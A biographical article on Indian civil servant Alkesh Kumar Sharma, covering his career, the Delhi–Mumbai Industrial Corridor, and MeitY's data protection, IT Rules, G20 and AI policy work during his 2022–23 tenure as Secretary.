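# Alkesh Kumar Sharma, Secretary of India's Electronics and IT Ministry in 2022–23

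## Career before the IT ministry, 1990–2022

Alkesh Kumar Sharma, born on 12 August 1963, is a retired officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), India's senior generalist civil service. According to The Secretariat's online profile *Alkesh Kumar Sharma*, Sharma was Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) from 5 May 2022 to 31 August 2023. A Secretary is the highest civil servant in an Indian central ministry, and MeitY is responsible for India's policy on the internet, data and artificial intelligence. People who follow AI know Sharma's name mostly because the ministry was planning IndiaAI, the national AI programme, during those sixteen months. Sharma spent the previous thirty years working on tourism, state-owned factories, highways and new industrial cities, and none of the earlier posts in Sharma's official biography concerned AI.

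### The service and the post of Secretary

A Department of Personnel and Training (2021) order lists Sharma as an IAS officer with the code "KL:90". The "90" is his batch, the year he joined, and "KL" is his cadre, Kerala, the state to which the government permanently assigned him. Officers enter through a national examination. According to Vaishnav and Khosla's *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (2016), 200,000 to 400,000 candidates compete each year and roughly the top hundred qualify for the IAS. Examination rank, vacancies and a rotating list of states then determine each officer's cadre, and at most a third of a cadre's officers may come from that state. Sharma is from Rajasthan, so he worked in Kerala as an outsider, like most IAS officers in their cadres.

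The state and central governments share control of these officers. Mayaram (2023) explains in *Reforming the Indian Administrative Service* that the centre periodically asks the states which officers are willing to serve in Delhi, then "empanels" (clears for appointment) those it considers suitable. Sharma went to Delhi three times, in 2004, 2012 and 2021, and returned to Kerala twice.

Rule 3 of the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961* reserves all of a ministry's business to the minister, or to officials acting under the minister's "general or special directions". Rule 11 makes the Secretary the administrative head. The Department of Legal Affairs' *Functionaries and Functions* also describes the Secretary as the minister's principal adviser on all matters of policy and as the chief accounting authority. As MeitY's Secretary, Sharma could therefore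 run the office and settle whatever the minister's general directions already covered, but he needed the minister for a new policy. Even a minister needs the agreement of another ministry, or of the Cabinet, for a decision that affects that ministry, and investment proposals above Rs 1,000 crore (Rs 10 billion) go to a Cabinet committee.

Mayaram, a former senior official, thinks that even the advisory part of the job has shrunk, because ministers transfer officers who give unwelcome advice. He estimates that a Secretary stays in a post for one to two years on average, which he considers too short to make any impact on a department. Sharma's tenure at MeitY was typical by that measure.

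### Kerala, Delhi and the highways, 1990–2015

Devex's *Alkesh Kumar Sharma*, a member's profile on a recruitment site for development workers, gives the most detail on his early posts. Sharma took a degree in agriculture in Rajasthan and another in rural management at Anand, in Gujarat. In Kerala he started as a sub-collector in the Devikulam part of Idukki district. He then served as additional director general of tourism and as general manager of the state's civil supplies corporation, before becoming District Collector, the head of a district's administration, in Thrissur and then Malappuram. He later returned to tourism as director and also ran the state's tourism company.

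Sharma's official biography makes its largest claim about his work in tourism. *H.E. Mr. Alkesh Kumar Sharma*, published by the UN's Internet Governance Forum, credits him with a "key role" in promoting Kerala as "God's Own Country" over two tenures and more than seven years. It supports this with tourism awards that went to the state. It also lists honours to Sharma personally, including two Best CEO awards from Kerala, a President's Medal for census work and a "Global CEO of the Year" title from the CSR Global Foundation. Such honours are common in official biographies and are weak evidence of how well he did the job.

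Sharma also ran several companies owned by the state of Kerala, including Kerala Minerals and Metals, Malabar Cement and the Kerala State Electronics Development Corporation. His post at the electronics corporation is the only earlier one with an obvious link to the electronics ministry. Its importance is hard to judge because the biography has no dates for it and the Devex profile omits it.

In June 2004 Sharma moved to Delhi as private secretary to the minister for housing and urban poverty alleviation. According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, he was in the core team of the Jawaharlal Nehru National Urban Renewal Mission, a programme for cities that the prime minister launched in December 2005. He then became national project director for urban development and poverty alleviation with the United Nations Development Programme. His official biography dates this post to 2006–09,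 and his Devex profile to February 2007 to June 2009. He then returned to Kerala for three years as the state's industries secretary and head of its industrial development corporation.

From September 2012 to October 2015, Sharma was a Joint Secretary, two ranks below Secretary, in the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways. His work covered national highway planning, land purchases, forest and environmental clearances, and tolls. He also chaired the Indian Highways Management Company, and his official biography credits him with implementing FASTag, the electronic toll system in which a reader at the plaza identifies a tag on the windscreen and charges the linked account. His posts make this plausible, but it is unclear how much of the system was his own doing. FASTag was the closest he had yet come to running a digital public service, though the land and clearance work prepared him more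 directly for what he did next.

### The Delhi–Mumbai Industrial Corridor, 2015–2019

On 12 October 2015 the government named Sharma chief executive and managing director of the Delhi Mumbai Industrial Corridor Development Corporation (DMICDC) for a three-year term, according to Business Standard's *Alkesh Sharma appointed CEO, MD of DMICDC* (2015). He held the post for almost four years. The corridor is a chain of planned industrial cities, airports and freight hubs across six states. It stretches 1,483 km from Dadri, near Delhi, to the Jawaharlal Nehru Port, near Mumbai, according to Business Standard's *Alkesh Kumar Sharma takes over as CEO of DMIC*.

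In 2011, four years before Sharma arrived, the Cabinet approved a grant of Rs 17,500 crore for seven cities, plus Rs 1,000 crore for preparing projects, according to PMIndia's *Expansion of the mandate of DMIC PI Trust Fund*. In August 2012 the commerce minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the grant would pass through a trust over five years and pay for trunk infrastructure. Each city would receive Rs 2,500 crore on average and Rs 3,000 crore at most. Japan had promised a further $4.5 billion in finance for projects with Japanese participation.

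Sharma described how a city is built in interviews with Shriyal Sethumadhavan of the trade magazine Construction World and Sai Manish of the newspaper Business Standard. The process begins with a master plan covering about thirty years. Before any roads were laid, the corporation added a digital plan, which Cisco and IBM drew up, showing where the sensors, cameras and control room would go. The state and central governments then sign agreements and form a joint company for that city.

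Sharma described the project's unusual financing in *We are on schedule and expect to complete some projects* (Sethumadhavan). The state contributes land, whose value counts as its shareholding, and the centre matches it in cash, up to 49 or 50 per cent of the equity. The cash pays for roads, water supply, sewers and effluent treatment. Their joint company hires the contractor, supervises the work and allots finished plots to manufacturers. It is also the planning authority, and Sharma wanted it to act as the municipality too, which he thought would need a constitutional amendment.

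Dholera, in Gujarat, is one example of the scheme. The region covers 920 sq km, which Sharma liked to point out is larger than Singapore. The first phase covers 153 sq km of this, including a 22.5 sq km "activation area" where building began in 2016, about 2.4 per cent of the region. Gujarat holds 51 per cent of the city company and the central trust 49 per cent, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Greenlights 12 New Industrial Cities Under NICDP* (2024). If the trust had paid in the full Rs 3,000 crore that the 2011 rules allowed, Gujarat's land would have had to be valued at about Rs 3,120 crore to produce those shares. Sharma put the cost of the activation area at about Rs 4,000 crore, so at least a quarter of it would still have had to come from other sources, such as loans or payments for plots.

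If a state has no land to contribute, it has no equity for the centre to match, and the centre releases no cash. This makes the programme fairly safe for the central treasury but very dependent on state governments. Sharma told Manish that land acquisition was "the most difficult thing in this project", and that work started only once a state had given an assurance that land would be available. At Bhiwadi, the site of a planned airport, acquisition had only recently begun because the government there had changed.

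His authority over funding was also limited. Under the 2011 rules, the corporation (now the National Industrial Corridor Development Corporation, or NICDC) recommended projects, and the trustees could approve sums of up to Rs 300 crore. Anything larger went to a Cabinet committee. In December 2016 the government widened the trust to cover industrial corridors across the country, and Sharma became its chief executive in addition to running the corporation. He then had a role in both the corporation's requests for money and the trust that considered them, but ministers still made the big decisions.

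By 2017 work was under way in four cities. These are the completion dates that Sharma gave Sethumadhavan:

| City | State | Area under development | Promised completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dholera | Gujarat | 22.5 sq km | March 2019 |
| Shendra, near Aurangabad | Maharashtra | 8 sq km | End of 2018 |
| Bidkin, twin town of Shendra | Maharashtra | 32 sq km, in phases | 2 to 2½ years of work, contract then out to bid |
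| Greater Noida | Uttar Pradesh | about 750 acres (3 sq km) | March 2018 |
| Vikram Udyogpuri, near Ujjain | Madhya Pradesh | 1,100 acres (4.5 sq km) | March 2018 |

Sharma said, "By and large, we are on schedule in all projects," but Manish's October 2017 article, *Alkesh Sharma talks about the rationale behind abandoning some projects*, described the corridor as a $100 billion scheme "plagued by project abandonments, land acquisition issues, and delays". The article acknowledged that the pace had picked up over the previous couple of years.

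One of the abandoned projects was a set of large gas-fired power stations. When Manish asked why the corridor had dropped them, Sharma began with the programme's history and the September 2011 decision to set up the trust. The power stations dated from the scheme's early planning, so his job in 2017 was to defend their cancellation.

Sharma defended the slow pace of the cities by arguing that cities grow slowly everywhere. Gujarat had made Gandhinagar its capital in 1969, and he said it still had only one hotel. A special company ran Milton Keynes, the English new town of the 1960s, until the 1990s. In Chengdu, China, he said, builders had finished 23 of a planned 54 sq km after more than two decades. Critics of China's new cities said the country had spent heavily on "ghost towns" where the utilities were already rusting, and Sharma wanted to avoid the same mistake. The corporation would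 therefore service a small area first, because investors would not come until they saw something on the ground, and then bring in industry, followed by schools and hospitals, and then housing. Builders had asked for 2,000 acres for townships. Sharma expected flats to sell, even if only to speculators, but still wanted factories first.

This reasonably answers the charge that the cities were small and empty in 2017, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of delay. Milton Keynes and Chengdu took decades to fill up after construction began, whereas the corridor's planners finished their master plans in 2011 and broke ground only in 2016. Most of that gap came before Sharma arrived, and they broke ground within about a year of his arrival, which counts somewhat in his favour. His figures also call for caution. He told Manish that 22 sq km were active across the four cities and that planning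 covered more than 150, but he had given Sethumadhavan almost exactly the same numbers for Dholera alone. The table above adds up to about 38 sq km even without Bidkin.

It is harder to establish how much had been built when Sharma left in September 2019. Contractors had been at work in all four places for about three years, Shendra had been allotting land since 2017, and every fixed date in the table had passed. By August 2024 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counted four projects as complete and presented Dholera, Aurangabad (Shendra and Bidkin together, 10,000 acres), Greater Noida and Vikram Udyogpuri as developed cities. "Complete" seems to mean serviced land ready for factories. The Bureau also described the programme as building "ahead of demand", which can leave ghost towns if the demand does not arrive. Sharma had feared that outcome, but the Bureau published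 no count of plants in operation or of residents, and without one nobody can say whether the cities avoided it.

Other parts of the plan moved far more slowly than Sharma had predicted. He expected to award the main contract for a freight hub at Dadri, beside Greater Noida, by September 2017, but the Cabinet approved the Greater Noida hub only at the end of 2020, according to *Cabinet Committee on Economic Affairs (CCEA) Decisions* (2020), a notice from the Embassy of India, Lisbon. The port city of Dighi in Maharashtra, where Sharma said the corporation already had about 5,000 acres, did not get approval until August 2024, and neither did the Jodhpur–Pali site in Rajasthan. As head of the corporation, Sharma could supply neither land nor Cabinet approval, so the delays reflect the programme's design more than they reflect on him, although he made the forecasts.

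Sharma's official biography calls the body he ran the National Industrial Corridor Development Corporation, but the corporation took that name only in February 2020, five months after he left. NewCities' *Alkesh Kumar Sharma* (2019), a profile from his last months in the job, uses the earlier name.

### Kochi and the Cabinet Secretariat, 2019–2022

When Sharma returned from Delhi, the Kerala cabinet put him in charge of Kochi Metro, the urban railway of the state's largest port city. Deccan Chronicle's *Alkesh Sharma new KMRL MD, Tomin CB chief* reported that he would also be responsible for Kochi's smart-city company and the planned industrial corridor from Kochi to Bengaluru. He took office on 27 September 2019, according to Kochi Metro Rail Ltd's newsletter, *Kochi Metro Life*.

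Earlier that same month, the metro had opened a five-station extension to Thykoodam and carried more than 100,000 passengers in a day for the first time. The company had also signed an agreement with Cochin Shipyard for the boats of the Water Metro, a ferry network run like a metro. Sharma inherited these projects and was responsible for continuing them. From May 2020 he was also Additional Chief Secretary for industries in the state government. His official biography describes him as "monitoring" many Kerala projects in these years, from a semi-high-speed railway to waste-to-energy plants, though that word does not show how far any of them progressed.

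Sources differ on whether Sharma's Kochi posts ended in March or April 2021. The official biography and the Devex profile give March, while PSU Watch's *Alkesh Kumar Sharma (IAS) given additional charge as Chairman, NACWC* and Indian Masterminds' *IAS officer Alkesh Kumar Sharma Appointed To High-Level UN Internet Panel* give April. The Department of Personnel and Training issued the order for his next job on 25 March, so some writers probably count from the order and others from the handover a few days later.

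After years at the corridor corporation, Sharma became Additional Secretary in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office directly under the prime minister that prepares Cabinet business and settles disputes between ministries. He handled proposals that the infrastructure, finance, industry and agriculture ministries submitted for Cabinet approval. The government promoted him to Special Secretary on 29 December 2021. He was Secretary (Coordination) by the time it also made him chair of India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2022. He moved to the Electronics and IT Ministry in May 2022, after about a year in the Secretariat.

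## Internet, data and G20 policy as Secretary, 2022–23

The government approved Sharma's move to MeitY on 2 May 2022 (Department of Personnel and Training order, 2022). He took charge three days later (Ten News Network, *Alkesh Kumar Sharma assumes charge as new Secretary for Ministry of Electronics*, 2022).

By then the ministry had gone just over nine weeks without a full-time Secretary, while K. Rajaraman, the telecommunications Secretary, ran both departments. Sharma's predecessor, Ajay Prakash Sawhney, retired on 28 February, according to IndianMandarins' *Appointments & recommendations (GoI)* (2022), published the same day. Sawhney's official biography, the Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, also gives February as the end of his term, so the 31 March date in Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary* looks like a mistake.

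The government gave Rajaraman charge of MeitY again from 21 May to 29 June 2022, while Sharma was on leave, according to Indian Masterminds' *IAS K Rajaraman Got Addl Charge of Secretary, Ministry Of Electronics* (2022). If Sharma took all of that leave, MeitY had its own Secretary at work for only sixteen days in the four months after Sawhney retired. At the start of September, Sharma in turn temporarily took charge of the telecommunications department, according to MediaNama's *telecom secretary*.

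Sharma answered to two ministers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, was also responsible for communications and the railways. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the Minister of State (a junior minister), also held the skills portfolio and did much of the work of explaining internet policy to the public.

The largest sum in Sharma's new job was for computer chips. Electronics B2B, a trade publication, put the government's support for chip factories and chip design at over $10 billion. It mistakenly called the scheme "DIR-V", the name of a separate programme to design processors. The Cabinet had approved the money in December 2021, while Sawhney was Secretary, but no company had yet won approval for a plant.

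At first the central government offered to pay 30 to 50 per cent of the cost of a chip factory, with the larger shares going to more advanced chips. In September 2022 the Cabinet raised the offer to half the cost for every kind of chip. In June 2023 it approved the first plant, in Gujarat, where the American company Micron would test and package chips made elsewhere. A month later the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn left a $19.5 billion joint venture with India's Vedanta that had applied for the subsidy to make chips. When Sharma retired that August, the Micron plant was still the only one approved under the scheme.

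### Data protection and the IT Rules

India had no general data protection law when Sharma arrived. In August 2022 the government withdrew a bill that had been before Parliament since 2019. The next month Sharma told a workshop in Hyderabad that new regulation was under way, as Botterman and Babu record in *Increasing Justified Trust in the use of the Internet in India* (2022).

MeitY published the replacement, the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, in November 2022. It required companies to have a person's consent, or one of a few other grounds, before using that person's data. Companies also had to secure the data, report breaches and erase what they no longer needed, and people could ask to see, correct or delete their data. A new Data Protection Board would hear complaints and impose fines, which in the final law can reach Rs 250 crore (Rs 2.5 billion). Chandrasekhar expected these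 penalties to cause "deep decisive behavioral changes" in how platforms handled data, according to the proceedings of the India Internet Governance Forum (2022), an annual meeting of officials, companies and civil society.

Critics objected mainly to the power that the bill gave the government. The government could exempt any state agency from the law by notification, and it would choose the members of the Board, which might have to judge complaints against the state. Transparency campaigners also opposed a clause that made it easier for officials to refuse right-to-information requests involving personal data. Chandrasekhar replied that the government would use its exemptions only in exceptional cases, such as national security, pandemics and natural disasters. But the Act also allows exemptions for public order and friendly relations with foreign states, grounds that a government could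 interpret very broadly.

Parliament passed the bill on 9 August 2023, and the president signed it two days later. In November 2025, the government issued the rules that bring the Act into force. The rules established the Board immediately but gave companies eighteen months to prepare, so most of the Act's protections are due to begin in May 2027.

Sharma headed the ministry that drafted the bill, but there is little sign of his own views on it. At the December 2022 forum he told the audience that the bill was open for comment until the 17th and that officials were "keenly looking at your suggestions", but he left explaining its contents to Chandrasekhar.

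MeitY also amended the IT Rules twice while Sharma was Secretary. These rules set out what online platforms must do about material their users post. Under the Information Technology Act of 2000, a platform is not liable for that material as long as it follows the rules. The ministry can therefore put heavy pressure on platforms by changing the rules, without a new Act of Parliament.

The amendments of 28 October 2022 required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting prohibited material. They also let users appeal a platform's handling of a complaint to a Grievance Appellate Committee, whose members the central government appoints. Digital-rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that this gave the government the final say over what people could say online. Chandrasekhar defended the amendments at the forum by pointing to three and a half months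 of public consultation. He also argued that governments had treated big platforms as innovators for too long and had fallen behind in making rules for them. That is a good argument for an appeal body, but it does not explain why the government should choose its members. Three committees began hearing appeals in March 2023.

The amendments of 6 April 2023 covered two unrelated subjects. One was online gaming for money, for which Sharma had promised "specific regulations" at the forum. Platforms could offer only games approved by an industry body that the ministry had recognised. The ministry never recognised any such body, and in August 2025 Parliament banned online money games altogether.

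The amendments' other subject was false news about the government. They allowed the central government to name a fact-checking unit, and a platform risked losing its legal protection if it kept up material about the government's business that the unit had marked as false. The Editors Guild of India objected that the government would be judging reports about itself. In court, the government replied that the rule covered only false statements of fact, not opinion or satire. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024, and within three years little remained of the April 2023 amendments.

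### The December 2022 address and the UN panel

Sharma's closing address to the same forum on 11 December 2022, which the India Internet Governance Forum printed in full, is an example of how he spoke in public as Secretary. He began by saying that he would not discuss internet governance with his minister in the room. He explained that officials draft talking points for both the minister and the Secretary, and "sometimes both of us end up taking the same set of talking points".

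He then covered most of the ministry's programme. He said India had to build laws that protected citizens' privacy, safety and data while ensuring that industry could grow, and that it should have a trillion-dollar digital economy within four to five years. He said people needed digital literacy as well as a connection, and an internet in their own languages, which he expected Bhashini, the government's translation project, to provide. He also said the internet had to be "open, safe, trusted, and accountable".

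In his speech to the same session, Chandrasekhar gave the same trillion-dollar target over four to five years, made the same point about languages and used the same four adjectives. Sharma described the four principles as very close to "our minister's heart and our heart". The joke about talking points was accurate, which is a good reason not to read such speeches as evidence of what Sharma personally believed.

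Some of the address sounds more like his own. He recalled panicking one day in the early 2000s, when he was a minister's private secretary, because he had left his mobile phone at home. He also described a UN meeting on internet safety where an Ethiopian minister turned the discussion to people who could not afford the internet. Sharma had also raised unequal access at the Hyderabad workshop in September, where he argued against "one-size-fits-all" solutions. He may well have cared about the subject, although it was also government policy.

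Sharma promised that the government would connect the remaining unconnected places within 500 days, then a moment later said 450. Either deadline fell in the spring of 2024, after his retirement. According to the forum's summary of its sessions, however, about 69 per cent of rural people had no high-speed broadband. The government's village network, BharatNet, had reached more than 125,000 villages since 2011, but many of the connections were underused. The gap in phone connections between urban and rural areas also seemed to be widening.

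The UN meeting in Sharma's story came from his seat on the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual conference on internet policy. The Secretary-General appointed him on 16 August 2022. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, the panel had ten appointed members and five who held seats because of their office. The appointed members included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's job was to give the Forum strategic advice and draw attention to its discussions, but it had no power to make rules.

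Cerf, who chairs the panel, told the December forum that Sharma "was the first to produce a written contribution" and had joined the panel's deliberations remotely. The remark was a courtesy to a host, and Cerf did not describe the contribution, but it shows that Sharma did some work in the role.

The appointment was for two years, covering the 2022 and 2023 conferences, and Sharma left MeitY before the second. He seems to have kept his seat, as a later members' list from the Internet Governance Forum still includes him under his old title of Secretary. The list was updated almost two years after he retired, since it describes another member, Karoline Edtstadler, as governor of Salzburg, a post she took up in July 2025. This is good evidence that he formally remained a member, but not that he was still active.

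### The G20 working group, February to August 2023

India held the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, from December 2022, so Sharma chaired the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, where officials negotiate the text that ministers later adopt. Sushil Pal, a joint secretary at MeitY, was co-chair. The working group met four times, in Lucknow, Hyderabad, Pune and Bengaluru, and worked on digital public infrastructure, cyber security and digital skills.

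Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, usually for identity, payments and data exchange, that governments and companies can build other services on. India's main examples are Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system. India wanted other countries to adopt the idea, preferably with Indian software. Sharma told the UN Development Programme (UNDP) that India's lessons could help other countries and that "we want to create a global knowledge hub", as UNDP reported in *Inspiring Collective Action on Digital*.

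A week before the first meeting, Sharma published a newspaper article, *Digital skilling in G20* (5 February 2023), which argued that the presidency was a chance for countries to cooperate on training. Kamaraj IAS Academy's *Digital skilling in G20* (2023), a digest for civil service candidates, does not name Sharma but has the same title and opening, and appears to follow his argument closely. According to the digest, employers everywhere were short of digital skills, and remote work meant that someone in Lucknow who knew AI could work for a company in South Africa, so qualifications had to count across borders. The article proposed that G20 countries recognise one another's digital skills, and that a "Centre of Excellence" collect good practice and guide them in doing so.

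The newspaper labelled the article as Sharma's personal views. If the digest is accurate, though, much of the article described MeitY's own training schemes, and it made proposals that India also took to the working group. It mentioned AI only as one of several technologies that workers should learn.

India set out its plans at a meeting in Lucknow from 13 to 15 February. According to the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *1st Meeting of Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)* (2023), the first day was for public workshops, the second for infrastructure and cyber security, and the third for skills. Other members broadly supported the three priorities. The April meeting in Hyderabad had 81 foreign delegates and included a workshop on mutual recognition of skills, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Second G20 Digital Economy working group meeting ends*.

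At the Pune meeting in June, the working group moved on to specific proposals. India wanted a "One Future Alliance" and a "One Future Fund" to help poorer countries build digital infrastructure, according to the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *3rd Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG) Meeting* (2023). Alongside the meeting, India held a summit for delegates from 50 countries and signed agreements to share its systems with Armenia, Sierra Leone, Suriname, and Antigua and Barbuda. These agreements were much easier to get because they did not need the consent of the other G20 members.

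When the group began meeting in Bengaluru on 16 August, Sharma told delegates that long consultation had produced a 17-page draft. Only minor issues had to be settled before it went to ministers, according to Sarkar Daily's *Bengaluru hosts the opening of the G20 Digital Economy Working Group meeting*. The delegates reviewed the draft for three days, and the ministers adopted the final text on 19 August.

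All G20 members agreed to all of the *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) except a paragraph on the war in Ukraine. Russia rejected the paragraph as outside the G20's mandate, and China said the meeting was the wrong place for geopolitics. India issued that paragraph as a chair's summary, which let the rest of the document pass unanimously.

India got its main wish, a description of digital public infrastructure that every G20 member accepted. The ministers described it as shared digital systems that should be secure and able to work together, that give fair access to services across a whole society, and that operate under law and respect human rights. They also welcomed a framework for building such systems, but a voluntary one, and added that countries could use other designs and even other names. Several of India's more ambitious proposals came out weaker than they went in:

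| India's proposal | What ministers adopted in August 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of digital skills | A "roadmap" to help countries compare digital skills |
| A Centre of Excellence to guide mutual recognition | A virtual centre that UNESCO would run as a store of good practice; ministers "recognise the value" of the proposal |
| A One Future Alliance and One Future Fund | Ministers "note the discussion" of the Alliance; the main text omits the Fund |
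| A global knowledge hub on digital infrastructure | Ministers "welcome India's plan" to build and maintain an online repository |

The change on skills matters most in practice. If countries recognise each other's qualifications, a worker can use a certificate from one country to get a job in another, but a roadmap for comparing skills does not yet make this possible. The ministers adopted cyber security principles to help businesses protect themselves, but these were also non-binding.

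Such dilution is normal in a body that works by consensus, and blaming the chair for it would be unfair. Getting all the members to accept one text on digital policy during the war in Ukraine was an achievement, though Sharma shares the credit with Pal, the ministers and the five international organisations that advised the group. The main text mentions AI only once, in a list of subjects that Brazil planned to take up when its presidency began.

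## AI policy during Sharma's tenure

AI barely appeared in the G20 text, but MeitY did a good deal of work on it at home. Some of the plans predated Sharma's appointment. The government had published a national AI strategy in June 2018, and MeitY already had a National Program on AI, which covered a data office, a national AI centre, training and "responsible AI". During Sharma's sixteen months, the ministry tried to build these plans into a larger programme, IndiaAI. Its two ministers made nearly all of the public statements about this work.

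### Data for AI: the draft policy and Bhashini

The large datasets needed to train AI systems were scarce in India. Government departments held a lot of data, but in separate systems that outsiders could not use, and most Indian languages had little digital text or recorded speech.

MeitY responded to the first problem with the draft National Data Governance Framework Policy of 26 May 2022. Departments would remove personal details from their data and offer it through a shared India Datasets programme, where researchers and start-ups could request it. A new India Data Management Office would set the standards and access rules. Private companies could voluntarily add their own data. A February 2022 version would have let the government sell data, but the ministry dropped that idea after criticism.

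Sharma probably had little to do with the draft, which came out while he was on leave and Rajaraman was in charge. Chandrasekhar promoted it afterwards. In November 2022 he said that the policy and the data office would help produce the next generation of AI start-ups, as Electronics B2B reported. The finance minister promised the policy again in the February 2023 budget, but it was still a draft when Sharma retired.

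In February 2023 Girish Chandra Murmu, the head of India's national audit office, complained that many departments' systems could not communicate with one another and asked whether the government could set common standards and formats, according to Outlook Business' *CAG Murmu Emphasises On Need For Adopting 'Audit Data Standards'*. If the government's own auditors could not link its records, start-ups were unlikely to be able to either.

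The language programme Bhashini moved faster. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched it in July 2022 at Digital India Week in Gandhinagar, according to the Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI* (2022). Sharma, who had just returned from leave, inherited this project too, since the finance minister had announced the underlying translation mission in early 2021.

Bhashini's public purpose is to let people use online services in their own language, including by voice. It also produces training data. The Digital India BHASHINI Division (2024) lists among its objectives free language data and AI models in the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. Business Today's *Explained* (2023) points out that small companies and start-ups can build on these without collecting all the data themselves.

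Volunteers contribute some of the data by doing any of four tasks: transcribing a recording, reading a sentence aloud, translating a sentence, or typing the words that appear in a picture. Each task produces a matched pair, such as a recording and its transcript, and speech and translation models learn from large numbers of these pairs. Our Vadodara, a local news site, reported that work on 11 of the 22 languages was complete at the launch. A weakness of the method is that the languages with the least data often have the fewest speakers online to donate more.

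### The Tokyo meeting and the GPAI chairmanship

India was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that began work in June 2020. Its experts carry out practical projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership carries no legal obligations, and the partnership focuses on applying existing principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

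Chandrasekhar represented India by video at the Tokyo summit of 21–22 November 2022. He urged members to think about "a common framework of rules and guidelines" on data governance, safety and trust, for both the internet and AI, to prevent harm to users. He also suggested that they set up research centres and jointly build AI platforms for all members to use, according to ThePrint's *India calls on global AI group members to come up with framework*.

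GPAI could act on the second set of ideas, which resembled its existing projects, but it was the wrong place for the first. On the same day Chandrasekhar asked for common rules, GPAI's council approved terms that steered it away from writing them.

The Indian press mostly reported the summit as the moment when India became GPAI's chair. Chandrasekhar had encouraged this by tweeting that India "assumes Chairmanship" on 21 November, as Ghosh reported in Entrepreneur India. In fact, the council had elected India to the first stage of a three-year rotation. GPAI has three chairs at any time, and each country spends a year in each role:

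| Role | Main duties | India's year |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming Support Chair | Proposes themes for the experts' work in the following year and supports the Lead Chair | 2023 |
| Lead Chair | Chairs the council, normally hosts the summit and represents the members in public | 2024 |
| Outgoing Support Chair | Supports the new Lead Chair | 2025 |

The years in the table come from Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government page. They match GPAI's *Ministers' Declaration* (2022), in which the ministers welcomed India as Incoming Chair for 2023 and named Japan as Lead Chair. France therefore handed the role of Lead Chair to Japan. *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also records that Japan would chair GPAI for a year from November 2022.

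MeitY seems to have understood that India was still only the incoming chair. Business Today's *Work together on framework to prevent user harm* reported that India had taken over the chair from France, but the ministry details it included listed India as "Incoming Council Chair". The ministry could fairly boast about the vote, in which India won more than two-thirds of first preferences, ahead of Canada and the United States.

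By July 2024, an Indian minister chaired the ministerial council of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) as planned, with Japan as outgoing chair and Serbia as incoming chair, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). India's year as chair began about four months after Sharma retired, following a summit in New Delhi in December 2023.

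While Sharma was Secretary, India's main task in GPAI was to prepare themes for 2024. India also had a seat on the Steering Committee, where governments and experts coordinate their work. GPAI's yearly ministerial meeting is for ministers or their deputies, but officials can attend its Executive Council, which meets three times a year. Sharma was senior enough to represent India on the council, though there is no sign that he did.

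Abhishek Singh, who ran the ministry's e-governance division, is the official who appears most often. In October 2022 he launched a set of responsible AI guides from Nasscom, the software industry's association, according to OpenGov Asia. The Internet Governance Forum (2023) listed him as head of IndiaAI and as a speaker at a GPAI session that year, together with Kavita Bhatia of MeitY's emerging technologies division. That session took place after Sharma had left, so it doesn't show who attended council meetings before then. It is consistent, though, with Sharma having left AI largely to a specialist, as is normal for a Secretary who is also responsible for chips, data protection and the G20.

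### The AI centres and the expert report

ChatGPT appeared a week after the Tokyo summit. In her budget speech on 1 February 2023, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced three centres of excellence for AI at leading universities. Two days later, the government's view was that generative AI was still in its early stages and that its impact would probably grow, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

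MeitY set up seven working groups to plan the centres and the rest of IndiaAI. P. J. Narayanan, a professor at IIIT Hyderabad, chaired the group on the centres. Its members came from three Indian Institutes of Technology and from companies including Microsoft and Intel, and a MeitY official convened it.

Progress was slow. On 9 August 2023, three weeks before Sharma retired, a member of Parliament asked which universities were on the shortlist, when the centres would open and how much money they would get. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Centers of Excellence for AI* (2023), Chandrasekhar replied that the working groups were considering how to choose universities and fund the centres, but he named no university, date or sum. A month earlier he had told the news agency IANS that Modi had sanctioned almost Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI, as reported in Lokmat Times'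 *Won't regulate AI, will create guardrails to curb AI user harm* (2023).

The ministry released the groups' report, IndiaAI, in October 2023, after Sharma had left the post. In its introduction, IndiaAI credits MeitY with setting up the groups and praises the prime minister's approach to development, but does not name Sharma. He was Secretary while the groups were working, so he probably approved or at least knew of the arrangements, though the recommendations are the experts' own.

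Computing power was the most expensive part of the experts' proposal. They wanted 3,000 "AI petaflops" at five sites, plus 2,500 for running finished models and 500 in smaller systems close to users. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, and "AI" means the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for training models. The five sites alone would have had fifteen times the capacity of the ministry's existing project, AIRAWAT, which had 200 AI petaflops.

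That was a big step for Indian researchers but small compared with the leading companies' computing capacity. An Nvidia H100, the most sought-after AI chip of 2023, delivers about one petaflop at the 16-bit precision common in training. By that measure, the five sites would need about 3,000 H100s. In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters with more than 24,000 H100s each.

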